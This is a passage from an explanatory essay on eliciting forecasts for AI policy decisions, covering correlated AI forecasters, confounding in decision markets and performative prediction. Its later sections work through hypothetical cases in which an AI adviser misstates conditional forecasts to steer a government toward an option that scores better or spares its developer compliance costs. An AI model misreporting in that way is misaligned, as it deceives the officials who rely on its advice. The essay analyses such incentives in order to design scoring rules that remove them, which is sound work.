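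The government also has to estimate ε. It can change only the memo and see whether the verdict changes. Della Penna notes that such tests can reveal leakage but can't show that it is small. A firmer guarantee has to come from how the system is built, for example by adding enough random noise that no single memo can affect the verdict much.

### When the references share an error

All these methods can reward an adviser for sharing the reference group's mistakes. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supports a 20 per cent chance of losing control, but AI forecasters trained on similar text all forecast 5 per cent. Under reciprocal scoring, another adviser that forecasts 5 per cent gets a perfect score, while one that forecasts 20 per cent gets a penalty of 0.15² = 0.0225.

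A self-resolving market can even increase the reward for a shared error. Suppose three AI forecasters update in turn on the same article, each treating it as separate evidence, as in the double-counting described earlier. The forecast rises from 50 per cent to 98 per cent, instead of the 80 per cent it would reach if the article were counted once. The first forecaster, which moved it to 80 per cent, then earns 0.45 units instead of 0.19.

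Settlement factorization doesn't prevent this either. An evaluator that is another copy of the adviser's model may make the same mistake even if it never sees the memo. Della Penna warns that separate prompts to one model can share biases and retrieved documents, and cites research in which language models favoured text they had written. He claims only that the method stops an adviser from influencing its own score, and treats errors shared by the advisers as a separate problem.

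Karger and colleagues mainly reply that the reference group should consist of people with strong records. If forecasters expect the reference group to be accurate, they gain nothing by imitating a popular mistake. Karger and colleagues also suggest using more than two teams, keeping membership anonymous so that friends can't collude, and having outsiders judge the reasoning. These are sensible precautions, but the COVID-19 forecasters also had strong records, and their median was still far too low. A strong record on questions that resolve within months is also limited evidence that someone can forecast 2050 accurately.

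Srinivasan and colleagues correctly point out that ordinary prediction markets need independent clues for the same guarantee of honesty. But an ordinary market eventually pays on the outcome, so a trader who spots a shared error can profit from it. In a self-resolving market, she profits only if she persuades later traders. Hossain and colleagues answer that evidence, unlike a bare probability, can be inspected. An outsider might notice that twenty submissions all rely on one article, although a language model acting as judge might trust that article too.

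Adding more AI forecasters to the reference group helps less than it seems. If their errors are equally large and each pair has a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them multiplies the variance of the error by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

With a correlation of 0.6, twenty models reduce the variance to 0.62 of a single model's, about what 1.6 independent forecasters would achieve. A thousand models would do hardly any better. A few people with different information, or models built from different data, may therefore improve the panel more than many more copies would.

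The analyst can estimate the correlation by asking the same panel about outcomes that will be known, such as how many incidents will be confirmed next year. She should compare the models' errors as well as their forecasts, because accurate forecasters will also agree with each other. If the errors mostly go in the same direction, the models' agreement about 2050 should count for little. Even if the errors look independent, the models may still share a mistake about 2050 that doesn't affect their forecasts for next year.

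## Telling the effect of an action from a correlation

An adviser can give honest, well-calibrated conditional forecasts and still lead the government to the wrong choice. In the evaluator example, the adviser put the chance of a serious incident at 50 per cent with the access law and 60 per cent without it. Those figures describe the law's causal effect, the difference the law itself makes. A conditional forecast instead describes how often incidents happen in the futures where parliament passes the law, and parliament may pass it because of something that also makes incidents more likely.

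Suppose that AI agents around the world might start causing trouble unusually often in the first half of 2027. The analyst calls this a wave, and its absence calm. A wave would alarm parliament, and agents that have begun to misbehave will probably go on doing so. On 1 January, when forecasting opens, the adviser believes the following:

| | Chance | Law in force by 30 June | Incident with the law | Incident without the law |
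|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave | 40% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Calm | 60% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The law lowers the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points in both rows. Its overall chance of being in force is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30, as before. But if it is in force, there has probably been a wave, because waves account for 0.24 of that 0.30, or 80 per cent. If it is not in force, the chance that there has been a wave is only 0.16 / 0.70, or about 22.9 per cent. The honest conditional forecasts are therefore:

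- with the law, 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70 per cent
- without the law, 0.229 × 90 + 0.771 × 40 = 51 per cent.

A minister who compared these numbers would think the law adds 19 points of risk and would reject it, even though it lowers the risk by 10 points. To find the effect, the analyst has to give a wave the same 40 per cent chance under both options. The chance of an incident is then 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 30 = 50 per cent with the law and 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 40 = 60 per cent without it.

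Statisticians call a common cause such as the wave a *confounder*. In notation that the computer scientist Judea Pearl made standard, the two quantities are

P(incident | law) = sum over conditions of P(condition | law) × P(incident | law, condition)

P(incident | do(law)) = sum over conditions of P(condition) × P(incident | law, condition).

The "do" means that someone brings the law into force regardless of the circumstances, so the law being in force is no longer a sign of a wave. The second formula gives the law's effect only if the listed conditions include every common cause of the law and the incidents.

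Under ordinary scoring, the misleading forecast does better on average. When the law passes, an incident follows 70 per cent of the time, so an adviser who says 0.50, based on the law's effect, should expect a worse Brier score than one who says 0.70.

The outcome can also cause the action. In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight imagines bets on whether carbon emissions will rise if a climate treaty becomes law. Traders might expect higher emissions with the treaty even if they think it does nothing, because rising emissions would frighten voters into demanding one. The analyst's deadlines prevent this, since an incident counts only if it happens after the date on which the law must be in force. But deadlines don't remove common causes. In another of Dynomight's examples, a billionaire who hates a company's chief executive buys the company,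 fires him and then ruins the company out of spite. The share price falls after the firing, but the billionaire's hatred causes both.

### The objection to decision markets

Robin Hanson, who proposed decision markets, described the problem in his slides for a 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. He warned that advice drawn from prices may contradict what traders know if they think the decision makers will use information that traders lack. He called this decision selection bias and thought it uncommon.

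Others later argued that confounding undermines the whole idea of decision markets. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) describes a market on whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would lead to a nuclear attack on the United States. In the example, there are seven equally likely states of the world. Clinton wins in three, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. Who wins doesn't affect whether an attack happens, so the chance of an attack would be 2/7 whichever candidate was elected. But the conditional chance is 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins.

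The confounder is whether Kim Jong-un stays in power in North Korea. Only he would attack, and Clinton wins half the time if he stays but only a third of the time if he falls. The traders all know this and agree that the choice of president doesn't affect the chance of an attack. They still price the contract on an attack at 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if she loses, because each contract pays according to how often an attack accompanies that election result, whether or not the result caused it.

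In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld connected this with philosophy by arguing that futarchy implements *evidential decision theory*, under which a person should choose the action that would be the best news about the outcome, whereas under causal decision theory she should choose the action with the best effects. A commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* points out that the comparison is slightly misleading, because the two theories differ only in unusual puzzles, while conditional prices can differ from effects in everyday cases. A minister who knows that there has been a wave learns nothing more about it from her own decision, so under both theories she should compare 80 per cent with 90. A trader in January doesn't have that knowledge, so she would learn something about the wave from the law's passing.

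Dynomight's 2022 article applied the objection to an actual play-money market. The market implied an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear weapon being launched in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4 per cent if it did not. Dynomight thought most of this gap probably did reflect the danger of the no-fly zone. But declaring one would also have revealed that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and such leaders might have taken other risks too. A reader can't separate these two explanations using the prices alone.

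### The coin market

All these examples leave the decision to voters or officials, who may act on information that traders don't have. In 2025 Dynomight argued that letting the market decide also fails to separate an action's effect from a correlation, and Bolton Bailey, a user of the Manifold prediction market, tested the argument with two imaginary coins.

Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59 per cent chance that this side is heads. People bet on whether each coin will land heads. Twenty-four hours before trading closes, everyone learns which side coin B lands on. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and returns all bets on the other one.

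Before the announcement, coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but traders were right to price coin B far higher. Its price was about 90 per cent, according to *Experiments with Futarchy*, a post from Manifold's newsletter. If B turns out to always land heads, its price will jump, the organiser will flip it and bets on it will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organiser will flip A and bets on B will be refunded. A bet on B that isn't refunded is therefore almost certain to win, so it is worth nearly a dollar, while a bet on A is worth 60 cents.

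The price of B would be a full dollar only if traders were sure that the market would pick the right coin after the announcement. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, allows for a chance that it picks the wrong one. If that chance is 5 per cent, B is worth about 96 cents, and if it is 14 per cent, B is worth 90 cents.

The early prices were a bad guide to the coins, but the market's eventual choice was good. It would choose B if B always landed heads and A otherwise, which gives heads with probability 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60 = 0.836, compared with 0.60 for always flipping A. Dynomight accepted that the prices were right by the time the market closed, and described a second version in which the closing prices might be wrong.

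In the second version, nobody knows when trading will end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and an equal chance that someone reveals whether coin B always lands heads. If B has the higher price beforehand, the organiser will flip it if the market closes first, or if the announcement comes first and B is always heads. The total probability of a flip of B is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. The probability that B is flipped and lands heads is 0.59, so a bet on it is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about 74 cents. This is consistent with B's higher price, even though B is the worse coin, and the organiser will flip it if the market closes before any announcement.

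The mistake lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the loss could be larger. If B had a 45 per cent chance of being always heads, the same calculation would give it a value of 62 cents, still above A. The market could then lead to B being chosen, with a 45 per cent chance of heads, over A, with a 60 per cent chance.

### Price, information, decision

Hanson agrees that both coin markets give badly biased prices and that acting on them naively would be a mistake. He replies that the problem is avoidable because, in both markets, traders set a price before new information comes out, and someone then uses that information to decide. He recommends deciding immediately after trading, so that no new information can come out between the two.

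The access law follows the same order. Traders set prices in January, a wave comes or doesn't come in the spring, and parliament acts by the end of June. Just before the vote, traders know whether a wave came. If it did, the prices should be 80 per cent with the law and 90 without it. If it didn't, they should be 30 and 40. Either way, the price is 10 points lower with the law, which counts in the law's favour. The January prices of 70 per cent with the law and 51 without it were misleading only because traders didn't yet know whether a wave would come.

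When the decision maker can't fix a date in advance, Hanson suggests running a new market at each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. In the second coin market, a bet on flipping B now would then be void if the organiser waited, so its holder couldn't benefit from a later announcement. That bet would be worth 59 cents, and a bet on coin A would correctly be worth more. If the organiser could wait until someone revealed coin B, a bet on waiting would be worth nearly 84 cents, more than a bet on flipping either coin now.

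*Experiments with Futarchy* goes further and compares the coin market to gerrymandering, a real flaw that someone has to engineer. It objects that nobody knows exact odds in real decisions, and that important facts are seldom scheduled to come out just before a decision. But the bias can arise without either condition, as with the access law, where traders only need to think that a wave is possible and would make parliament more likely to act.

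Hanson also argues, in *Decision Selection Bias*, that the problem is rare. He considers a company whose board knows exactly what its shares would be worth with and without the chief executive, and always makes the better choice, while traders know only the range of possible values. For one range, the shares are worth more on average without her, but the conditional prices favour keeping her. He built this range as a worst case, and most of the others he drew did not reverse the advice. This is weak evidence that the problem is rare in real decisions, because nobody knows which of his ranges they resemble. His example also leaves out events, such as the wave, that change both the decision and the outcome.

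A conditional price can rank two options in the wrong order even when the market makes the decision, as Dynomight argues. But Hanson is right that in all these examples the error comes from information that influences the decision and is missing from the price. They mainly disagree about how easily an institution can keep such information from influencing the decision. A company with a scheduled board vote has a better chance of doing this than a parliament that can bring a bill forward after any bad week.

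### Bias from inside the market

Even a market that decides at a fixed time may set the wrong price, because traders learn from one another until it closes. Dynomight gave an example in 2022 in which a blogger reads a banned commenter's appeal only if a market gives it more than a 25 per cent chance of success. Suppose the price of one appeal is 30 per cent and a trader thinks the true chance is 20. If she is right, other traders will probably come to agree with her, the price will fall below 25 and her bet will be void. If she is wrong, the price will stay above 25 and her bet will count. She therefore has little reason to bet, and when traders like her stay away, the price remains too high.

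In 2026 a critic of futarchy made the stronger claim that traders' beliefs about one another can create the bias without any outside event. Suppose the chance of an incident with the access law would really be 50 per cent. Parliament promises to pass the law if closing prices show a lower chance of an incident with it than without it. Traders believe the market would favour the law only if somebody had secretly learned of a coming wave, so they price an incident at 80 per cent with the law and 60 per cent without it. Parliament therefore doesn't pass the law, and all bets conditional on it are void, so nobody loses money by holding the belief.

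A wealthy trader could break this pattern. If her bets alone pushed the price from 80 to below 60, the law would pass because of her and not because of a wave. The true chance of an incident would then be 50, so she would expect to profit from having bet against one at prices between 80 and 60. But she would be betting against people who might know of a wave, and she couldn't easily tell whether they did. The belief can therefore persist if nobody has enough money and confidence to test it.

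This argument shows that obeying the market doesn't guarantee prices that reflect effects. The critic claims that traders would hold such beliefs by default, but that claim rests on theory, and how often they would is an empirical question. The bias should be smaller when traders already share good information about background conditions, because they then learn little from the market's choice, but this is also when a government needs a market least.

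### Closing the gap between price and decision

Making the decision immediately after trading is the simplest fix, but it prevents the government from using anything it learns later or planning with the January prices. Anders_H also points out that a binding promise to follow the market limits the government to a single measure of success. If parliament keeps the right to weigh the law's benefits against its drawbacks, it may also act on things that traders don't know. Even a fixed decision time attracts last-minute news. Hanson would average the prices over a short, announced period and pay traders more for information just before it, to bring the news out early.

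Deciding promptly doesn't help if the government knows something traders don't. Suppose only the national cyber security agency can see the wave, and it briefs ministers in private. The prices just before the vote would still be 70 and 51 per cent. Hanson proposes letting people with inside information trade, or publishing what they know. If the agency's staff could bet, they would trade until the prices reached 80 and 90 per cent, or 30 and 40, depending on whether they had seen a wave.

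Letting the agency's staff trade on the secret would reveal it to anyone watching the prices, which the agency may want to avoid. Ordinary traders would also lose money to the staff, so some would stop trading. An official with a large bet might try to influence the vote. Publishing a summary of the agency's findings would avoid the last two problems, though traders would have to trust that it left nothing important out.

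### Leaving some decisions to chance

Medical researchers deal with confounders by assigning treatments at random. Dynomight describes a way to do the same in a decision market without making every decision random. After trading ends, the decision maker rolls a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, all bets are void and she decides however she likes, including by following the prices. If it lands on 20, she tosses a coin to choose the option, and the bets count.

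It matters which bets count. The table gives the honest forecasts for the access law under four rules.

| Rule | Incident with the law | Incident without the law |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament always decides, and all bets count | 70% | 51% |
| A coin decides 5% of the time, and all bets count | 68% | 52% |
| A coin decides 5% of the time, and only bets on those decisions count | 50% | 60% |
| A lottery blocks 5% of the laws that parliament passes, and traders bet separately on passed and blocked laws | 70% | 80% |

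A little randomness hardly helps if the bets count every time, because most laws that pass still follow a wave. Under the third rule, the law's passing gives no information about whether there was a wave, so the forecasts show the law's effect.

The fourth rule adapts a suggestion by Hanson. Adopting policies at random could be expensive, so he proposes only rejecting some at random, about 5 per cent of those the market would otherwise have accepted. He expects this to give good estimates of what happens when a policy is rejected. A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asked whether the bets would have to be conditional on the random rejection. In the access law example, they would. If traders make a single forecast for all cases without the law, the random rejections raise it only from 51 to 52 per cent. If they bet separately on randomly blocked laws, the forecast is 80 per cent, since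 four in five of those laws would also have followed a wave. Comparing this with the 70 per cent forecast with the law gives the correct 10-point benefit. This is the average benefit in situations where parliament would pass the law, and it may differ in others.

In the example, the third rule would add little risk. The coin would pick the worse option 2.5 per cent of the time, and that option raises the chance of an incident by 10 percentage points, so the average chance would rise by only 0.25 points. The rule would be much harder to defend politically, because a minister would have to explain to the public why the government had decided a safety law at random.

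Traders would pay more of the cost. A bet on the law would count only one time in forty, so an expected gain of 10 cents on a bet certain to count would fall to a quarter of a cent. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes voiding 99.9 per cent of markets and raising the rewards a thousandfold to compensate. A sponsor willing to spend 10,000 dollars on a market would offer 10 million, payable one time in a thousand, and might buy insurance against that payout for about 10,010 dollars. Commenters replied that traders would still have to tie up their own money and would want more than a thousandfold increase to accept such long odds, and that a market in which bets rarely count would be cheap to manipulate.

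One commenter suggested running a thousand markets together and letting only one, chosen at random, count. Traders could then use the same money in all of them. Dynomight had proposed something similar for research funding, with markets on a hundred expensive trials. The funder would pay for five chosen at random, settle the bets on those, and use the other prices to choose ten more. Random selection suits a foundation with many similar grants to make, but not a government with one access law. It also can't be used to estimate the effect of an action that someone else controls. A company that fears a lawsuit, for example, can't randomize whether its rival sues.

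Some decisions are already nearly random. Hanson has suggested election markets in which bets count only if the vote is very close, so that luck largely determines the winner. Bets on the access law could count only if parliament passed or rejected it by two or three votes. Most of these bets would be void, and a close vote may have effects of its own. Dynomight imagines a candidate who would start riots after a narrow defeat but accept a clear one. A market on close elections would then make the other candidate look more dangerous than she usually is. In another of Dynomight's repairs, the decision maker usually follows the prices, and the bets are larger when she takes an option that she had only a small chance of taking.

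### Stating the background conditions

The analyst can ask more questions without intervening in the decision. She asks the adviser for the chance of a wave, and for the chance of an incident with and without the law, both after a wave and in a calm year. The adviser puts the chance of a wave at 40 per cent. After a wave, the chance of an incident is 80 per cent with the law and 90 per cent without it. In a calm year, it is 30 per cent with the law and 40 per cent without it. Weighting these forecasts by the chance of a wave or a calm year, she calculates an overall chance of 50 per cent with the law and 60 per cent without it. She can score each conditional forecast whose condition comes true. She will rarely be able to score the one for a law passed in a calm year, because that combination has only a 6 per cent chance.

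Each yes-or-no background condition doubles the number of questions. Ten conditions make 1,024 combinations, and asking about each with and without the law takes 2,048 forecasts. Anders_H considers this impractical for markets, and adds that experts may disagree about what the confounders are or change their minds before the contracts pay. An AI adviser could easily answer 2,048 questions, but almost none of the answers would ever get a score.

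Choosing the wrong conditions can also hide the effect. Suppose the analyst adds "developers fix at least ten serious flaws" as a background condition. The law is meant to work partly by finding flaws, so comparing only futures that meet this condition would hide much of its benefit. She should include factors that influence both the law and the incidents, and leave out those that the law changes. Dynomight dislikes this approach because people often can't tell which factors are which, though most of social science relies on it.

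### Asking for the effect directly

If the advisers aren't traders, the analyst can just ask them what the law would do. The analyst could write: "Suppose the government will decide on 30 June by tossing a coin. What is the chance of a serious incident if the coin brings the law into force?" Because a coin decides, the law's passing would not be a sign of a wave, so the adviser should answer 50 per cent. If asked for the chance when the coin keeps the law from coming into force, the adviser should answer 60 per cent.

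Nobody will toss the coin, so these answers never resolve. Even if the law passes, the analyst can't fairly score the 50 per cent forecast against what follows, because parliament will probably have acted after a wave. She could instead score the answers against another group's, as in the COVID-19 study of reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters assumed that the government adopted each policy immediately. Or she could also ask the adviser for the ordinary conditional forecasts. The gap between 70 and 50 per cent would show how far the adviser sees the law as a symptom of trouble, and she could ask what the trouble is.

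Published expert surveys don't always make clear which quantity they asked for. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports on 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how it would change under various conditions. The median expert gave these answers:

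| Condition | Chance in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving problems in experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, and AI companies protect their models against jailbreaks (prompts that defeat safeguards) while the law makes DNA suppliers screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

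All of these are conditional probabilities. That is the right quantity for the test result, because a test score doesn't cause epidemics and the government wants to know how worried to be if it sees such a score. The Institute used similar wording in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a follow-up about a randomised trial of whether language models help people with laboratory work. Forecasters said that a fivefold improvement in a repeat of the trial would be "associated with" a doubling of the chance of an outbreak.

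The safeguards are different, because governments and companies can choose them and want to know their effect. The Institute concludes that they could substantially reduce the risk. But according to its memo on the study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, experts assumed the AI capability and then gave their forecasts "depending on mitigation measures being in place". An expert could take this to mean that someone imposes the measures on the world as it is, or that the world has adopted them, in which case she might also consider what else would be true of such a world.

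The second reading could make the measures look better than they are. Suppose governments are either vigilant or lax, and vigilant ones are more likely to require screening and also better at stopping attacks in other ways. The expert believes the measures cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.35 per cent under vigilant governments and from 1.3 to 0.85 per cent under lax ones. She thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that governments are vigilant if the measures are in place, and a 10 per cent chance if they are not. Her conditional forecasts are then 0.9 × 0.35 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.40 per cent with the measures and 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.25 per cent without them. These match the survey's figures. A reader who took the difference between them as the effect of the measures would put it at 0.85 percentage points, but the expert believes it is only 0.45.

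The bias could also go the other way, if governments adopt screening only after a frightening near miss. The survey's 1.25 per cent is conditional only on the AI capability, so it may already include some futures with safeguards. The answers are still useful evidence that experts think the safeguards help. But a government weighing the benefit of screening against its cost would need to ask the question again, with wording that makes clear that the measures are adopted by chance.

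## Rewarding an adviser whose forecast changes the decision

Decision selection bias can make even an honest adviser's forecasts misleading. An adviser may also have a reason to lie, because the Brier score rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect what happens, and a government asks for advice in order to act on it.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Computer scientists call a forecast performative if making it can change the outcome. A forecast of high crime in a district, for example, may bring more police there and so reduce crime. According to *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the subject, the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance changes the world instead of describing it.

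Some performative questions have no correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example about COVID-19, in which officials impose social distancing if a forecaster puts the chance of many infections above 50 per cent. Distancing always keeps infections low, and without it there are always many. A forecast above 50 per cent therefore leads to few infections and a forecast of 50 per cent or below leads to many, so any number the forecaster gives will be wrong.

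Conditional forecasts avoid this problem. A forecaster can say that the chance of many infections is 0 with distancing and 1 without it, and both numbers stay correct whatever the officials do after hearing them. This works only if the conditions cover every way people might react to the forecast. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a professor who asks for a forecast of how much he will enjoy each nearby restaurant. If he hasn't said what he would order, a low forecast might lead him to choose a cheap dish, which he then doesn't enjoy. Similarly, a published forecast of trouble under the access law might make developers more careful even after the law has passed.

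With conditional forecasts, the adviser can now influence which option the decision maker picks, and therefore which of the adviser's forecasts gets scored, although the adviser can no longer change the outcome of each option.

### Why an adviser may prefer the worse option

In 2010 the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed how this can go wrong. In their example, which Hudson retells, option 1 has a 0.5 chance of a good outcome and option 2 has a 0.25 chance. The decision maker asks one adviser for both probabilities and chooses the option with the higher probability. She rewards the adviser by the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the adviser gave to the outcome that occurred. This score is never above zero, and higher is better.

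| Report | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option taken | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.69 |
| Option 1 understated | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56 |

The adviser can expect a better score by lying about option 1 so that the decision maker chooses option 2, which cuts the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 25%. The false forecast is never scored because nobody takes option 1. The adviser is scored only on option 2, whose outcome is easier to predict because it is bad 75% of the time.

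Othman and Sandholm proved that changing the scoring formula can't solve this problem in general. Their proof assumes that the decision maker consults one adviser, always takes the option whose forecast she likes best, and uses a symmetric scoring rule, which treats all outcomes alike, whether good or bad. Under these conditions, no scoring rule can guarantee both that the adviser is honest about the best option and that the decision maker takes it.

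With two possible outcomes, any symmetric scoring rule that strictly rewards honesty also gives an honest forecaster a better expected score the further the true chance is from one half. So there will always be cases in which the forecaster expects a better score from a worse option, because the better option is close to a coin toss and the worse one is more predictable.

The problem doesn't arise in every decision. In the evaluator example, the chance of a shutdown failure is 0.16 with the access requirement and 0.24 without it. The expected Brier penalties for honest forecasts are 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.134 and 0.24 × 0.76 = 0.182, so the adviser also prefers the safer option. For serious incidents, the chances are 0.50 with the law and 0.60 without it, and the expected penalties are 0.25 and 0.24. If the government will choose whichever option has the lower forecast, the adviser can reduce its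 expected penalty by 0.01 by forecasting a 0.61 chance of an incident with the law. The gain is small, but the false forecast would never be scored because the law would not be adopted.

Checking this adviser's track record wouldn't expose the problem, because the forecasts that get scored are all honest and would look perfectly calibrated. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about forecasts without conditions. They can match the frequencies of outcomes exactly and still lead people into a poor situation where the forecasts explain none of the differences between cases.

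In a decision market, the temptation is slightly different, because a trader earns money by improving on the previous price. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The market's current forecasts are a 2/3 chance of a profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that the chance for solar is only 1/3. She can earn money for correcting the solar forecast only if the company invests in solar. If she reports her beliefs honestly, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, which she believes is the worse choice, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a unit.

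### Choosing every option with some probability

Chen and colleagues' solution is to give every option some chance of being the one taken, and to divide the adviser's score by that chance. If the decision maker takes option *a* with probability φ, the adviser receives

score for the forecast about *a* / φ.

The score for an option with a 5 per cent chance of being tried is therefore multiplied by 20. The multiplier offsets the chance that the option is never scored, so the adviser's expected total is the same as if every option were tried and scored.

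Suppose the government takes the option with the better forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other option 5 per cent of the time. If the adviser honestly reports a 0.50 chance of a serious incident with the law and 0.60 without it, its expected penalty is

0.95 × (0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.24 / 0.05) = 0.49.

If the adviser claims 0.61 with the law, the government will probably not pass the law. But the expected penalty for that false forecast now rises to 0.25 + 0.11² = 0.262, which brings the total to 0.502. Steering the government therefore no longer helps the adviser.

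Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. If students know which questions she is more likely to mark, they will neglect the others. They have reason to work equally hard on every question only if she might mark any of them and gives more weight to the ones she rarely marks.

The method requires a positive probability for every option, however bad. If the government will never take an option, two advisers who disagree only about that option will get the same scores for the same reports, so the scores can't give both of them a reason to say what they believe. The government doesn't have to announce the probabilities beforehand. The adviser only has to trust that every option has a chance and that the government will divide the score by the actual probability of the option it chose.

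The government can make the chance of the worse option very small, but the payments then become erratic. Suppose it charges the adviser 10,000 dollars per unit of Brier penalty. If the law doesn't pass and there is no incident, the forecast of 0.60 has a penalty of 0.36, for which the adviser would normally pay 3,600 dollars. If the law had only a 5 per cent chance of not passing, the adviser would pay 72,000 dollars, and if that chance were one in a thousand, 3.6 million. Few advisers could accept such a contract. Hudson adds that training an AI system this way requires very large amounts of data when the probabilities are very small.

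Wang and Pfeiffer adapted the rule to traded contracts. If an option has a 5 per cent chance of being chosen, a winning contract on it pays 20 dollars instead of 1, but the buyer loses her stake if the decision maker chooses another option. Someone who pays 60 cents and believes that the good outcome has a 70 per cent chance expects to get back 0.05 × 0.70 × 20 dollars = 70 cents. Her expected gain is 10 cents, compared with half a cent under the usual refund rule. But she will lose her 60 cents more than 96 per cent of the time.

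Simulations provide some evidence that the difference in incentives matters. In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) had simple learning programs advise on a choice between two urns. Two-thirds of the balls were red in the desired type of urn, and one-third in the other type. The programs received separate clues about the urns, took turns revising a shared forecast and learned from their scores. When the choice was random and the scores were divided by the probability of that choice, the programs soon learned to report accurately. When the favoured urn was always chosen, manipulation appeared, but the choices were often still surprisingly good, so a flawed incentive doesn't always ruin the decision, at least in a setting this simple.

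### Paying for results

Another approach, which gives up symmetry, lets the expert choose the option and gives them a share of the value the decision maker gets from it. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer analysed such contracts in 2020. Under these contracts, the expert wants what the decision maker wants, so nobody has to choose at random.

In the evaluator example, the government thinks the access requirement is worth its costs if it lowers the chance of a shutdown failure by at least 5 percentage points. It could therefore pay the adviser 100,000 dollars if there is no failure, and deduct 5,000 if the requirement is in force. The adviser expects to earn 0.84 × 100,000 − 5,000 = 79,000 dollars if it recommends the requirement and 76,000 if it recommends voluntary access, so it should recommend the requirement. Chen and colleagues show that a single expert can be given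 the right incentives for a broad class of goals, including maximizing expected value.

The difference between the two recommendations is only 3,000 dollars. If the adviser belongs to a company that would spend 50,000 dollars complying with the requirement, the government would have to make the payments nearly 17 times as large to outweigh that cost.

The government must also put its goal into the contract before it hears the advice. Hudson points out that the method can fail if the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. An adviser with this contract would gain from any option that left shutdown failures unrecorded. A recommendation alone also contains no probabilities that the government could check or use for other decisions.

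### Advisers with a stake in the decision

So far the adviser has cared only about its payment. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in the park or in a banquet hall. She asks the local weather forecaster for the chance of rain, but he is related to the hall's owner, and an ordinary scoring rule might not stop him from exaggerating that chance.

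Boutilier's answer is a compensation rule. The mayor pays the forecaster an ordinary score minus whatever he gains from her decision:

payment = score for the forecast − adviser's benefit from the decision.

Once the adviser adds his private benefit, the two benefits cancel, and he maximises only the score. The rule works when the decision doesn't affect the event in the forecast, as with rain. It therefore solves a different problem from Othman and Sandholm's, in which each option has its own chance of success and nobody sees the results of the options not taken.

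In the evaluator example, suppose the government will pass the access law if the adviser puts the chance of a wave of trouble from AI agents in early 2027 at 35 per cent or more. The adviser believes the chance is 40 per cent, but its company would have to spend 50,000 dollars on compliance if the law passed. Under a Brier score worth 1 million dollars, reporting 34 per cent costs the company 0.06² × 1,000,000 = 3,600 dollars on average and saves it 50,000. If the government promises to pay the company 50,000 dollars if the law passes, reporting 34 per cent no longer saves the company money and still costs it 3,600 dollars on average.

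To set the payment, the government has to know how much the company stands to lose. Suppose it knows only that the loss is between $40,000 and $60,000, and it offers $50,000. The company can then gain at most $10,000 by changing the decision. Misreporting by *d* costs the company *d*² million dollars, so it won't shift its forecast by more than 10 percentage points. Boutilier proves more general limits of this kind. He also notes that such misreports change the decision only when the honest forecast is near the threshold, where the decision maker loses little by choosing wrongly.

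The adviser also has to be willing to take part. If the company thinks that, without its advice, the government will reject the law, it may prefer to stay silent. To prevent this, its payment plus its private benefit must be at least as good as what it could expect from its favourite decision. That becomes expensive when the stakes are large, and voters may object to paying a company for being regulated. Boutilier advises looking for experts whose interests are small or close to the decision maker's own. For an AI adviser, that would mean avoiding one whose developer would be subject to the law.

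### Scoring a proxy

An adviser has no reason to influence the choice if its score doesn't depend on what happens after the choice. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, suggest scoring forecasts against a proxy, which is other evidence of how good an option is. In their simplest version, the decision maker already has private evidence. She asks the advisers to forecast it, scores them against it, and then takes the option that looks best.

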